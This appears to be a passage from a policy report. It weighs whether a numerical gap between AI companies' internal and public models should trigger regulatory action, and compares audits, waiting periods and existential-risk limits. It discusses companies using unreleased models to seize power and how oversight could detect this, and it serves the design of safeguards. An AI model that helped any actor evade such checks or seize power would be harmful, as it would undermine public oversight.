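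### Could a number trigger action?

A law could require action when a company's gap passes a set figure, such as 5 or 10 points. Anthropic's record shows how arbitrary that figure would be. Brinton calculated from METR's chart that the company's gap averaged about 5 points from late February to late September 2026. The average rises to 5.4 when the weeks that Fable was off sale are taken into account. Whether Anthropic exceeded a limit of 5.2 points would therefore depend on how the law treated that withdrawal, which the government itself had ordered. Mythos Preview was about 8 points better than the best public Claude when it arrived, so it would not have triggered a limit of 10. Nobody knows how large a gap must be to be dangerous, because no company has yet used one to take power.

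In the worked example, which uses invented companies, 440 other companies have a large gap for every 45 power-seekers that do, or nearly ten for each. Acting on the gap alone therefore makes sense only if the benefit of catching one power-seeker is at least ten times the harm of treating an innocent company the same way. Sending an auditor to read the access records easily meets that standard, but ordering the company to switch off its model is much harder to justify.

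Companies would adapt to a rule that penalized large gaps, which weakens the argument that the risk of a catastrophic seizure of power justifies even drastic action. If a gap of 10 points led to a heavy penalty, a company that cautiously held back an unsafe model could avoid the penalty by releasing the model early, and a dishonest company could avoid it by reporting a gap of 9. The rule would therefore penalize companies that stayed cautious and reported honestly.

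A numerical threshold is easier to defend if crossing it only leads to questions. Doctors start screening people for some cancers at a set age, even though the risk doesn't suddenly jump at that age, and a worrying result leads to a second test before any surgery. Similarly, if a gap lasts for 90 days, a regulator could require the company to explain it and let an evaluator check who is using the model and why. The regulator could then adjust the threshold based on how often these checks found problems.

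Lifland, Halstead and colleagues consider a more ambitious limit, on existential risk itself (the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster), and give 1 per cent a month per company as an example. A company that stayed at the limit all year would run a risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent. Few voters would accept that from one company, let alone from five. No one can yet measure such a risk well enough to tell 1 per cent from 3 per cent. The group considers such a limit ideal in principle but admits that it would need more preparation and could be hard to carry out well.

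Waiting periods also rely on an arbitrary number, but they avoid the hardest problem with a gap trigger, which is that a regulator has to guess whether a particular company is cautious or seeking power. They apply to every company with a significantly better model. As AI progress speeds up, a wait set in days also becomes stricter because it keeps researchers further behind the newest model, while a rule that let companies stay 90 days ahead of the public would become looser.
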